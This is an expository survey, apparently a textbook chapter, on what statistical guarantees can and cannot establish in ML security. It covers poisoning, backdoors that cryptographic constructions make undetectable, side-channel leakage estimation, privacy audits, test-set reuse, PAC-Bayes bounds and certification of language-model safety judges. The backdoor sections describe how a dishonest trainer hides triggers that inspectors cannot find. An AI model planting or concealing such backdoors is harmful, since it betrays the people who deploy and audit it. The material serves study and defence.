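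In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with a model's training. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first known example to 2006, when researchers attacked software that generated signatures for computer worms. Malware detectors are vulnerable because their training data often comes from platforms where anyone can submit files. Antivirus software usually labels these files, so the attacker may not control the labels, but some attacks work without changing any.

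A uniform-convergence bound weakens only slightly when an attacker poisons a small fraction of the training set. If an attacker replaces 60 of 60,000 training files, the empirical risk of every function in the class changes by at most 0.001. The bound held for all functions at once on the original sample, so it holds on the poisoned sample once 0.001 is added to it, whichever function training returns. To raise the average error substantially without raising the training error, the attacker would have to replace many more files.

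Most dangerous poisoning attacks aim to make the network misclassify inputs the attacker chooses, rather than to raise its average error. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern to some training examples and gives them the label the attacker wants. The network learns to associate the pattern with that label and later misclassifies any input that contains it. Ordinary files almost never contain the pattern, so the average error on them hardly changes. The bound on average error therefore still holds, even though the attacker can get any file past the network by adding the pattern to it.

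Poisoning may require only a few examples. In a news item about an earlier edition of its taxonomy, NIST mentions attacks that control only a few dozen training samples. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a slide presentation by Vassilev (2025), gives a figure of about 0.001% of the data for poisoning generative AI systems, which would be 10,000 examples in a collection of a billion.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

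The threat is greater if the attacker trains the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on held-out applications and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor and sells customers a service that changes a few digits of an application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the classifier approves it.

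One way to plant a backdoor in any classifier uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier checks whether certain small details of an input form a valid signature for the rest. If they do, it gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it gives the original answer. Without the key, finding even one input on which the two classifiers differ is computationally infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions, so the altered classifier generalises as well as the original.

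Someone who reads the program could notice the signature check, but the second construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks whose first layer has random weights. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but chooses the random numbers so that they contain a hidden pattern. Distinguishing these numbers from truly random ones would require solving problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

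The inspector cannot use a covering-number bound to detect this second kind of backdoor. If an efficiently computed bound differed noticeably between clean and backdoored networks, the inspector could use it to tell them apart, which would contradict undetectability. The same is true of weight norms, margins and test errors.

Goldwasser and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about robustness. Suppose a training algorithm returns classifiers that no permitted alteration can fool, and someone has an undetectable backdoor for that algorithm. No efficient test can then distinguish the backdoored classifier from a robust one, although every input can be altered to fool the backdoored classifier. A certification method that never approves a vulnerable classifier would therefore have to reject nearly all the robust ones too. An engineer who estimated the empirical adversarial risk by running attacks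 would find a value near 0, although the true value is close to 1.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the second construction covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses program obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that remains impractical, to extend the idea to larger networks.

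*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also reports a weakness in one version of the second construction. Someone without the secret key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides.

Their own backdoor works in deep networks and resists detection even by an inspector with unlimited computing power. The first layer must be a fixed random Gaussian matrix that compresses n inputs into m numbers, and the remaining layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The trainer hides a vector z in the matrix such that adding z to an input hardly changes the output. An attacker could use this to give a very different file almost the same score as a harmless one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find pairs of inputs with such similar outputs.

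If n inputs are compressed to m numbers, the backdoor lowers accuracy by at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, and the same quantity limits how well any test can recognise it. Compressing 10,000 inputs to 100 numbers gives 0.1, which is a weak guarantee of secrecy, while compressing them to one number gives 0.01. The result does not cover detectors whose first layer is learned from data.

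Removing a backdoor without detecting it is also difficult. Goldwasser and colleagues show that signature backdoors can survive further training by gradient descent. Adding random noise to each input can help, but only if the engineer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. A cryptographic proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure would have to cover the random numbers used in training. Even then, it would not help a customer who relies on the trainer to choose the procedure.

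### Where the guarantee does help

An informative finite-sample bound still rules out real failures. A detector that has memorised its training files and guesses on all others cannot have a risk of 0.1%, and nor can one that an attacker has made less accurate on files in general by poisoning. If a detector with a 0.1% bound starts to make mistakes on 5% of files, the source of the files has probably changed, and the engineer can look for the cause.

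Random errors also matter. A mail filter that processes a million messages a day with a 1% error rate makes 10,000 mistakes a day, and reducing the rate to 0.1% prevents 9,000 of them. Most of those mistakes involve ordinary messages that nobody designed to fool the filter.

Attacks can also be a small share of the difficult cases. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing webpages that passed uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, or about 2%. The attackers used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

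If attackers contribute at most 2% of a filter's traffic and the rest comes from the original source, a risk of 0.1% on that source limits the error over all traffic to about 2.1%. This bound may be enough to plan how many analysts to employ, but it does not limit the error on the attackers' files, all of which might get through.

Aviation regulators have a stronger reason to want such guarantees, because many of the hazards an aircraft system must handle don't involve an attacker. Average error over a representative source is therefore closer to what regulators need to know. In slides on its MLEAP project, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, calls performance on unseen data one of the main concerns in safety-critical applications and lists quantifiable guarantees among the project's aims. EASA would still need separate evidence about deliberate interference.

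### What official guidance asks for

NIST's taxonomy distinguishes accuracy (average-case performance) from robustness (worst-case performance). Vassilev and colleagues report that systems optimised only for accuracy tend to be less robust, and that making them more robust can reduce accuracy. A bound on ordinary risk is therefore evidence of accuracy but not of robustness.

They also state that for many tasks no machine-learning algorithm has been proved secure, so designing defences is ad hoc and fallible. Many existing defences have experimental support but no provable guarantees. Adaptive attacks, which target a particular defence, have often broken defences that passed fixed tests.

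Vassilev goes further in the slides, stating that AI algorithms have no information-theoretic security guarantees at all. This is easy to misread, because the taxonomy describes methods for proving that a classifier's answer cannot change under sufficiently small alterations. Those proofs are valid, but they cover only the specified alterations and do not secure the whole system.

The taxonomy also describes the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues as "information-theoretically undetectable", which would mean that even unlimited computing power could not reveal them. Goldwasser and colleagues claimed only that no efficient test can detect them. An auditor with unlimited computing power might therefore find such a backdoor, but an auditor using today's computers could not if the cryptographic assumptions hold.

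Vassilev and colleagues still recommend adversarial testing before deployment, because it can block many attacks and raise the effort an attacker needs. For high-stakes uses, they suggest organisations may need other measures as well. Their guidance is voluntary and deliberately sets no acceptable level of risk. In aviation, EASA has responded to the European Union's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, intended to maintain the current level of safety.

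## Measuring information leakage with learned classifiers

So far, the classifier has been the attacker's target, but a security evaluator can also train one to act as the attacker. A chip's power use and a program's running time can depend on the secret data they process, and engineers call this unintended source of information a side channel. The evaluator runs the device on known secrets, records its power use or timing, and trains a classifier to recover each secret from its recording. The better the classifier does on new recordings, the more the device must be leaking.

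To claim that a device is safe, an evaluator needs a lower limit on the error of every possible attacker. The covering-number bounds give an upper limit on a trained classifier's error, which proves that the device leaks at least a certain amount. A high error in an attacking classifier makes the device look safe, even if the evaluator just trained the classifier badly. An upper limit is more useful for a malware detector, where a high error shows that the detector is bad.

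### Estimating the best attacker's error

The Bayes risk is the error of the best possible attacker, who sees one output and guesses once. Suppose a secret bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a program runs fast on 80% of zeros and 30% of ones. The best attacker guesses 0 after a fast run and 1 after a slow one, which is wrong for 20% of zeros and 30% of ones. The Bayes risk is therefore 25%, compared with 50% for guessing blindly.

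*F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) estimates the Bayes risk without knowledge of the system's internals. Earlier tools counted how often each secret produced each output. Counting gives no information about outputs missing from the sample, so it needs a huge sample when there are many possible outputs. F-BLEAU instead uses nearest-neighbour rules, which guess the secret behind the most similar output in the sample or take a vote among several similar outputs. The versions it uses are universally consistent, so their error converges to the Bayes risk for every system, but with no guaranteed rate.

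The table shows how many examples each method needed before its estimate converged on four of the test systems.

| System | Counting | Nearest neighbour | Vote among neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth noise, 100 secrets, 10,000 outputs | 35,016 | 333 | 458 |
| Random probabilities, 100 secrets, 100 outputs | 10,070 | 10,070 | 10,070 |
| Contrived "spiky" system, 2 secrets, 10,000 outputs | 22,908 | 29,863 | 62,325 |
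| San Francisco locations with added noise | Did not converge | Did not converge | 19,948 |

No method can be the fastest on every system. This follows from David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, which compares learning rules by their expected loss on outputs missing from the sample. Averaged uniformly over all possible systems, this loss is the same for every rule, including random guessing. Nearest-neighbour rules do well in practice because similar timings or power measurements usually come from the same secret. This pattern does not hold for the spiky system, where counting is faster.

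A leaky system can also look safe under all these methods, even after many examples. For example, a device might output a random whole number below a million that is even if the secret bit is 0 and odd if it is 1. The Bayes risk is 0. After 10,000 examples, only about 1% of the possible outputs have appeared. For the rest, the nearest number in the sample is about equally likely to be even or odd, so the measured error is still above 49%.

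Cherubin and colleagues recommend running several estimators and choosing the one that converges fastest. They could check convergence on their synthetic systems because they knew the true Bayes risk. An evaluator with a real device can see only that the error curve has stopped falling, and the curve for the even-or-odd device would look flat near 50%. Since no classifier's true error can be below the Bayes risk, stopping too early makes the device look safer than it is.

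### Attackers with other goals

Some attackers get several guesses, or want only part of the secret. *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (Romanelli and Palamidessi, 2020) estimates the g-vulnerability, an attacker's best expected gain under a gain function g chosen by the evaluator. For example, the gain could be 1 if either of two guesses is right, or it could increase as a guessed location gets closer to the true one.

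An ordinary classifier can learn the best guessing strategy from modified training data. If one guess would earn 5 points for the secret behind a recording and another would earn 1, the recording enters the training set five times labelled with the first guess and once labelled with the second. The classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on data of this kind also has the highest expected gain.

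The hypothesis class is finite because there are finitely many outputs and guesses, so their error bound uses the number of functions in the class instead of a covering number. As in the simple covering bound, the proof adds up failure probabilities, so the number of training examples required grows with the logarithm of the number of functions. The proof uses Bernstein's inequality instead of Hoeffding's because it is tighter when the gain varies little.

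In one experiment, the attacker sees one of 16,000 possible outputs and names two of ten possible secrets. A strategy assigns one of the 45 possible pairs to each output, so there are 45^16,000 strategies. The formula requires about 50 million training examples but fewer than 1,000 validation examples to keep the training and validation errors within 0.05 each, with 95% confidence. (The corollary gives 0.05 as a limit on the total, but two errors of up to 0.05 can add up to 0.1.) The experiment used at most 50,000 training examples. Romanelli and Palamidessi acknowledge that their bounds are generally not tight, and they found the estimates much more accurate in practice.

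The bound is far more useful when the attacker has a narrower goal. In another experiment, the attacker already knows six bits of a 128-bit password and tries to infer the seventh from a response time sorted into 128 bins. There are then only 2^128 possible strategies, so the same formula requires about 77,000 examples.

The method can miss rare successes. A password checker that reports only success or failure will almost never report success on a random guess, so the sample will probably contain no successes and the estimated g-vulnerability will be 0. If a success is very valuable to the attacker, the true g-vulnerability may be far from 0.

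### Bits per trace

An attacker with a chip can usually record many encryptions that use the same key. Each recording, called a trace, may reveal very little, so evaluators measure leakage in bits per trace. The true leakage is the mutual information, which is how much one trace reduces uncertainty about the secret on average. At 0.1 bits per trace, an attacker needs at least about 80 traces to recover a random byte with near certainty.

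Two devices can leak the same mutual information but have different Bayes risks. Suppose one device reveals a whole 64-bit key on one run in eight and nothing otherwise, while another always reveals the same eight bits of its key. Both leak an average of eight bits per run, but a single guess at the key succeeds with probability 1/8 against the first and 1/2^56 against the second.

Nobody can calculate the mutual information exactly without knowing the true distribution of the traces. Masure, Cassiers and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bounds and Convergence Rates for Side-Channel Security Evaluators*, therefore study what an evaluator can learn about it from a trained model. For each trace, the model assigns a probability to every possible value of the secret. The evaluator scores it with

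entropy of the secret + average of log₂(probability assigned to the correct value).

A random byte has 8 bits of entropy. A model that assigns 1/256 to every value scores 8 − 8 = 0. A model can score 0.1 bits by raising the typical probability of the correct value to only about 1/239. A badly trained model can score below zero by assigning tiny probabilities to correct values.

| Quantity | Model and traces scored | Relation to true leakage |
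|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | The true probabilities, on new traces | Equal |
| Perceived information | The trained model, on new traces | Never higher |
| Learnable information | The best model in the class, on new traces | Never higher |
| Training information | The trained model, on its own training traces | Can be higher or lower |

The training information is useful because training scores are optimistic. The learnable information is the score that the best model in the class achieves on new traces. This model does not depend on the training data, so its expected score on a training set is also the learnable information. If training always returns the model with the highest score on the training set, that model scores at least as high there as the best model does. The expected training information is therefore at least the learnable information, though the training information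 from a single training set can be lower.

Overfitting made a detector's training error misleading, but here it makes the evaluator's estimate cautious. The argument needs no cover because it concerns one model fixed before the evaluator draws any data. A cover is needed only to prove how quickly the training information and the perceived information converge.

The hypothetical information, an earlier measure, is a model's score on data drawn from the model itself. Bronchain and colleagues conjectured in 2019 that it was an upper limit on the perceived information. Masure and colleagues disproved this by fitting Gaussian models to a simulated chip protected by masking, a countermeasure that combines each secret with random numbers. The hypothetical information was above, equal to or below the perceived information, depending on the amount of noise.

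Counting trace frequencies requires no assumptions about a model and gives an estimate that is, on average, at least the true leakage. However, the excess is proportional to the number of possible traces. At 8-bit resolution, each additional measurement per trace multiplies that number by 256, so the evaluator needs 256 times as many traces for the same accuracy.

### How the rate for networks arises

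In the analysis of neural networks, each of the Q possible values of the secret has its own network with L layers. In the formulas below, W is the number of weights in each of these networks, not the width, and N is the number of traces. Masure and colleagues show that, apart from constants and logarithms, the perceived information is within √(QWL/N) of the learnable information. The proof has four steps:

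1. If the scores on training traces and new traces differ by at most ε for every model in the class, then the trained model's perceived information is within 2ε of the learnable information.
2. A theorem by David Haussler limits the probability of a larger difference to 2·exp(−ε²N/(64B²)) times a covering number. Here B is the largest possible loss, and the cover measures absolute differences between losses on 2N traces.
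3. A cover of each network's scores yields a cover of the whole model. The sizes of the Q covers multiply, so the metric entropy is about Q times that of one network.
4. The pseudo-dimension limits the metric entropy of one network. By the result of Bartlett, Harvey, Liaw and Mehrabian, it is at most a constant times W·L·log W.

The metric entropy therefore grows like QWL, and solving for ε gives the square root.

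The paper's summary table also gives a faster rate of QWL/N, which holds only if some setting of the weights reproduces the true leakage distribution exactly. Doubling the number of traces is then enough to halve the error.

The summary omits a large factor. In the detailed result for networks, the bound is multiplied by 2·Q^(3/2)·R·L·S^(L+1), where R limits the length of a trace and S the Frobenius norm of each layer. For a byte, Q is 256. For networks with 100 inputs and one hidden layer of ten units, with R = 10 and S = 2, the factor is 1.3 million. With 450,000 traces, the bound on the error exceeds 100 million bits. The secret contains only eight bits, so the bound is vacuous for these values, although Masure and colleagues cite this result as an example when they call the constants "reasonably small".

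Their experiments are better evidence for the faster rate. In simulations, the gap between training and perceived information shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N as the number of traces, N, grew more than a hundredfold. This held even for models that could not reproduce the true distribution. An evaluator can therefore measure the gap on a small sample and extrapolate it without relying on the formula's constants.

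### A 0.1-bit claim about a real chip

Masure and colleagues tested this approach on AES-HD, a public dataset of 500,000 traces from a reprogrammable chip running the AES cipher without countermeasures. The secret was one byte of the cipher's internal state in the last round. Each trace has 1,250 measurements, and they used the 100 around the strongest signal. They trained models on up to 450,000 traces and kept the rest to estimate the perceived information.

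An evaluator who wants to check a limit such as 0.1 bits per trace compares it with both estimates:

- If the perceived information is above the limit, the claim is false, apart from sampling error. The trained model is itself an attack that extracts more.
- If the training information is below the limit, models of this kind cannot extract that much, again apart from sampling error. This holds even if the perceived information is negative and the trained model is useless as an attack.
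- If the limit lies between the two estimates, the evaluator needs more traces.

About 100,000 traces were enough to determine whether the chip leaks less than 0.1 bits per trace to linear models. The evaluator could have predicted this from about 10,000 traces. For example, a gap of 1 bit at 10,000 traces should fall to about 0.1 bits at 100,000.

The conclusion is most reliable for logistic regression, a linear model for which standard software can find the highest training score. The other main linear method, pooled Gaussian templates, estimates averages and a shared covariance instead of maximising the score, so the argument for an upper limit does not apply to it directly. For neural networks, gradient descent may stop below the highest training score, so the measured training information could be lower than the learnable information.

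### When the two estimates agree on the wrong value

The training and perceived information both converge to the learnable information, which can be well below the true leakage. For example, a masked chip might combine a secret bit with a random bit, so that each trace shows two bits that are equal if the secret is 0 and different if it is 1. Anyone who compares the two bits can read the secret from a single trace, so the true leakage is 1 bit.

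A linear logistic model cannot compare the two bits. Each bit on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so the best such model always assigns probability 1/2 to both values of the secret, and its learnable information is 0. As the number of traces grows, the training information falls towards 0 and the perceived information rises towards 0. An evaluator who sees the two estimates converge could conclude that a completely insecure chip leaks nothing.

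Adding the product of the two bits as an input solves the problem here, but the number of products grows quickly when a chip splits its secret into more parts. With 100 measurements per trace, there are 4,950 products of two different measurements and 161,700 products of three. Masure and colleagues point out that a network can represent such combinations with far fewer weights. In their simulation of a masked chip, a network extracted more information than the quadratic and Gaussian models, but it needed at least 100 times as many traces.

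Masure and colleagues state this limitation clearly, although their diagram uses the label "guaranteed security" when the training information is below the target. For AES-HD, the guarantee covers only linear attacks on the 100 selected measurements. An evaluator can try richer models, but close agreement between the two estimates never shows that the model is rich enough.

### When one failed attack rules out all others

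In *Theoretical Guarantees for Model Auditing with Finite Adversaries*, Diaz, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) ask under what conditions one attacker's failure implies that every attacker fails. They study attacks on a trained model that may reveal whether a person's record was in its training data, or some sensitive attribute of that person. The attacker is a network with one hidden layer of k units, trained on a limited number of examples.

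The secret is −1 or +1, and the loss is the squared difference between the secret and the attacker's estimate. The best possible estimate is the average value of the secret for each output of the target model. If a network differs from this best estimate by a root-mean-square distance r, its expected loss is r² above the minimum. By a theorem of Andrew Barron, some network with k hidden units achieves

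r ≤ (diameter of the set of outputs) · C / √k.

The Barron constant C measures how sharply the best estimate varies with the output. To calculate it, we split the estimate into waves and add up their sizes, each multiplied by its angular frequency. If the estimate is a single wave that completes one cycle between −1 and +1 as the output goes from 0 to 1, C is about 6.3. A network with about 4,000 hidden units is then enough to get within 0.01 of the minimum loss.

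If the wave completes 500 cycles over the same interval, C is about 3,140 and the formula requires about a billion units. A smaller network might find no leakage even though an attacker who knows the frequency could guess the secret correctly 82% of the time. Without a limit on C, the smaller network's failure does not rule out such an attacker.

The remaining step is to get from the expected loss to the loss on the auditor's sample. This is easier than going from sample loss to expected loss and needs no cover, because the network in Barron's theorem does not depend on the sample. A bound for a single function therefore shows that its sample loss is close to its expected loss. The lowest sample loss of any network with k units is at most the sample loss of this network, so if the lowest sample loss is high, the minimum expected loss over all attackers must be high too. The sampling error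 can still grow with C.

The argument requires the auditor to find the lowest possible loss on the sample, which Diaz and colleagues assume the attacker can do. If training stops at a loss of 0.9 when 0.3 is attainable, the auditor will wrongly conclude that every attacker does badly. The auditor also needs a limit on C, which depends on the unknown best estimate. Diaz and colleagues calculate it for a linear classifier on a mixture of Gaussian distributions, and note that C is small when the target model preserves privacy. But an auditor who assumes C is small for that reason is assuming that the model preserves privacy, which is part of what the audit should establish.

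### Auditing a released model for privacy

Privacy audits usually claim only that a model leaks at least a certain amount. They measure this against differential privacy, a proven limit on how much one person's data can change an algorithm's output. If the privacy parameter is ε, seeing the output changes the odds that a record was in the training data by a factor of at most e^ε. An attack that is good at guessing which records were in the training data therefore gives a lower bound on ε. Such an audit can disprove a claim of strong privacy but cannot confirm one, because a poor attack gives a low bound even for a model that leaks a lot.

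*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Even et al., 2026) compares three privacy audit designs. The oldest retrains a model many times with and without a chosen record. One-run audits train it once, randomly including or excluding many records. Both need control over training, which an outside auditor of a large commercial model rarely has. The zero-run design uses only the released model, some records known to be in the training data and some known not to be.

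The audit can overstate the leakage if records are not included at random. In an example from Cebere and colleagues, the known members are books published before 2020 and the known non-members are books published after 2023. A classifier can tell the two groups apart by topic and vocabulary, even if the audited algorithm always gives the same output and so leaks nothing.

The mistake can be large. If a coin flip decides whether each record is included and an attack is right 95% of the time, the odds of a correct guess have risen from 1:1 to 19:1, so ε is at least ln 19, or about 2.9, ignoring sampling error. But if the text of each record already gives odds of 9:1, the model's output has improved them only by a factor of 19/9, and the lower limit on ε is ln(19/9), or about 0.75.

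To correct for differences between members and non-members, the auditor estimates each record's propensity score, the probability that it is a member given its contents alone. Cebere and colleagues propose two corrections. The first treats the difference between the groups as a separate leak and removes its effect from the overall result, which can be too cautious when the groups differ greatly. The second adjusts the guess for each record and gives tighter bounds.

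The corrections were tested on a simple noisy sum, a CIFAR-10 image classifier and the language model GPT-2-small. The non-members were generated images for the classifier and generated text for the language model. Ignoring how members and non-members differed could give invalid lower bounds. The corrected bounds stayed valid, and they were still informative when the two groups overlapped enough.

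The propensity score comes from a learned classifier, and a poor classifier makes the audited model look worse. If the classifier misses a difference in vocabulary that the attack exploits, the audit wrongly attributes the effect of that difference to the model. Cebere and colleagues therefore include the uncertainty of the propensity scores in their limits and give a criterion for rejecting propensity models that fit badly.

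## Choosing evidence for a security-critical classifier

Before gathering evidence about a malware detector, an engineer should write down the exact claim the security team needs to believe. It might be that the detector mislabels at most 1% of files from the usual source, that changing each measurement of one particular file by up to 0.05 cannot disguise it, or that the released model does not reveal whose files it was trained on. Each claim requires different evidence, most of which does not involve covering numbers.

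### A fresh test set

An engineer can support a claim about average error by testing the finished detector on new labelled files from the same source and counting its mistakes. These files must not have influenced training or the choice of detector. With 10,000 test files, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error within 0.014 of the measured error with 95% confidence. The calculation needs no cover, so it doesn't depend on the number of weights in the network.

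An exact binomial calculation gives a tighter limit when mistakes are rare. For 100 mistakes in 10,000 files, Hoeffding's inequality limits the true error to 2.2% and the exact calculation to 1.2%. With no mistakes, the exact limit is 0.03%, because a detector with a higher error rate would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. If a detector catches all 3,000 files in a test set of malware, the same calculation limits its rate of missed malware to 0.1%.

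The guarantee weakens if the engineer keeps using the same test set. Measuring one detector to within 0.01 takes about 18,400 files. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a formula by which measuring 100 detectors takes about 41,500 files, if the engineer chose all of them in advance. The formula fails if each result influences the next design. A new test set for every detector would restore the guarantee but require 4.1 million files in total.

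Suppose the engineer scores 1,001 detectors that guess at random on the same 10,000 files, reverses the answers of those that score below 50%, and takes a majority vote. Each detector now scores slightly above 50% on the test files by luck, and voting combines these small gains. The vote scores about 60% on the test set but is right on only half of new files. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) gives a general limit on the gap between accuracy on the test set and on new files, which grows to the order of √(k/n) after k uses of this kind on n test files.

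Reusing a test set in ordinary research seems to do much less damage. Hundreds of published results use the same 50,000 ImageNet images. When researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by the original procedures, accuracy generally fell, but *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that reuse explained little or none of the drop. Models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones. The drop points to a different problem, which is that the error rate changed even when researchers carefully tried to reproduce the original data source.

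*Dive into Deep Learning* advises engineers to consult a test set as rarely as possible and to demote it to a validation set after each round. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a method for checking many detectors against one test set, and also shows that the test set can stay reliable if the results reported from it have short descriptions. For example, a colleague could keep the test set and tell the engineer only whether each detector passed. Twenty rounds allow about a million sequences of answers, so the engineer could have submitted at most about a million different detectors. With 10,000 test files, applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them at once gives a margin of ±0.030 on each measured error rate.

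### A short description in place of a cover

If labelled files are scarce, the engineer may want to train on all of them. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds allow this because they need no test set. The engineer states a preference among functions before seeing the data, and the bounds use that preference in place of a cover.

The covering proof divides the failure probability δ equally among N functions, but the shares need not be equal. The engineer can give each function h on a list a prior weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow it a failure probability of δ·P(h). With probability at least 1−δ, every function on the list then satisfies

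risk of h ≤ empirical risk of h + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The penalty ln(1/P(h)) is ln N when the weights are equal, as before, but the engineer can give a function a smaller penalty by assigning it more weight in advance, however many others the list contains. The loss needs no margin because the bound applies to the function itself rather than to an approximation of it.

We can set a function's weight from the length of a computer file that describes it. If no description is the beginning of another, we can give a function with a description of b bits the weight 2^(−b), and the weights add up to at most 1. The penalty ln(1/P(h)) is then b·ln 2. For the trained network, b is its own compressed size, rather than the 240 million bits that the weight-rounding cover required for every function.

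PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to a classifier that draws a function at random for each prediction. The prior is the distribution over functions chosen before training, and the posterior is the one chosen after it. The penalty becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior is from the prior. If the prior is uniform over 1,024 functions and the posterior is uniform over 256 of them, the penalty is ln 4 = 1.4, compared with ln 1,024 = 6.9 for a single function. The bound covers the average error over the random draws. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that the bound holds however training selects a function.

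*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recounts the early successes. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound for a neural network by searching for the posterior that minimised the bound. Later researchers compressed networks to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds at the scale of ImageNet, and in 2022 a better compression method gave an upper bound of 40.9% on the error of MobileViT, an ImageNet classifier. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes has an error of 99.9%. A 2024 PAC-Bayes bound was non-vacuous even for adversarial risk on CIFAR-10, but like many other PAC-Bayes bounds, it covers only networks with random weights.

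### Bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, in nats. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and 20 training tokens and 3 bits of storage per parameter. The bound on the generalisation gap is about 1.8 nats per token, on top of a training loss of about 2.

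The bound totals 3.8 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of 2% for the correct token. The training loss corresponds to 14% and uniform guessing to 0.002%, so the bound is informative but far from tight. It covers only new draws of the next token in the training contexts, so it provides little information about performance on new kinds of text.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi et al., 2026) shortens the description by recording how a model learned instead of its weights. A student model generates candidate training examples, and a teacher model trained on real data selects which ones the student is trained on. Anyone with the student's starting weights and the same random numbers can repeat the training from a list of the teacher's selections. Each selection takes few bits to record when the two models make similar predictions.

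For language models with about 20 training tokens per parameter, the description takes roughly one bit per parameter. Using one bit per parameter in Finzi and colleagues' example reduces the gap from 1.8 nats to about 0.7. Qiu and colleagues report the best bounds so far for models with billions of parameters, and their bounds tighten as models grow. However, the guarantee applies to the student, so an engineer who wants to release the teacher would need another argument.

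### Certifying a safety judge

Security teams are rarely interested in next-token loss. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certify a language model that classifies another model's responses as safe or unsafe. They freeze the weights of an existing safety model and train only a few extra parameters, called an adaptor. The frozen weights add nothing to the bound because they do not depend on the certification data.

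In one configuration for a model with eight billion parameters and 32 layers, the adaptor has one two-bit number per layer. Describing the adaptor would take 576 bits if each layer had its own 16-bit scale, or 80 bits if all layers shared one. If the judge mislabels 5% of 10,000 training examples, the paper's formula gives a bound on its error of about 14% with 576 bits and 8% with 80.

The shared scale gave the tightest bound in every case across five safety models and four benchmarks. The adaptor's complexity mattered more than the frozen model's size. An engineer can pick the best of K configurations after training by adding log₂ K bits, rounded up, to the description.

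A test set can be better even when data is scarce. With 1,000 labelled examples and an error of 5%, the compression bound for the 80-bit description is about 17%. Training on half the examples and testing on the other half gives a bound of about 7%, provided the judge is still as accurate. The compression bound is the better choice only if holding data back would make the judge much worse.

A very short description may also need a good prior. Some engineers adapt a model by searching for a good prompt instead of changing its weights. A 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 216 nats to describe if the prior gives every such prompt equal probability, so the simple bound is vacuous with 100 examples. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) therefore recommends more informative priors.

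All these bounds assume that the data source stays the same. For a safety judge, the prompts must come from the same users, and the responses from the same model with the same settings. Lamb and colleagues say that a change to any of these requires a new calculation. The frozen model must also be independent of the certification data, which it would not be if its developers had trained it on the same public benchmark.

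### Randomised smoothing for one input

A claim about one file requires a method that examines that file, such as randomised smoothing. This method makes many copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common label. The guarantee applies only to the resulting new classifier, called the smoothed classifier.

The method works because moving the input slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily. Suppose there are two labels, the noise has standard deviation σ, and the original classifier calls a noisy copy malicious with probability p. If an attacker changes the input by a distance d, this probability is still at least

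Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation. The smoothed label cannot change while this value exceeds 1/2, so it is safe up to a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p). *Position* (2025) gives the formula for any number of labels:

radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(lower limit for the top label) − Φ⁻¹(upper limit for the runner-up)).

The limits are needed because the engineer can only estimate the probabilities by sampling. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses σ = 0.5, 10,000 noisy copies and a failure probability of 0.001, which are typical settings for ImageNet. If 9,900 of the copies have the same label, the lower limit is 0.9865 and the radius is about 1.1. If all 10,000 do, the radius is 1.6, and ten times as many copies would raise it only to 1.9.

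A radius of 1.1 may be smaller than it sounds. An ImageNet input has 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1. An attacker who changes them all by the same amount reaches the radius when each has changed by about 0.003, which is less than the gap between adjacent brightness levels in an ordinary image file with 256 levels. The certificate covers much larger changes to each pixel if the attacker alters only a few.

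*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses because a certificate may be wrong, usually with a probability below 0.1%, and because each image takes thousands of passes through the network. The first objection seems weaker, since lowering the failure probability to one in a billion in the example reduces the radius only from 1.11 to 1.06. The amount of computation is a real obstacle, although *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up. *LipNeXt* avoids sampling by limiting how quickly a network's scores can change with its input.

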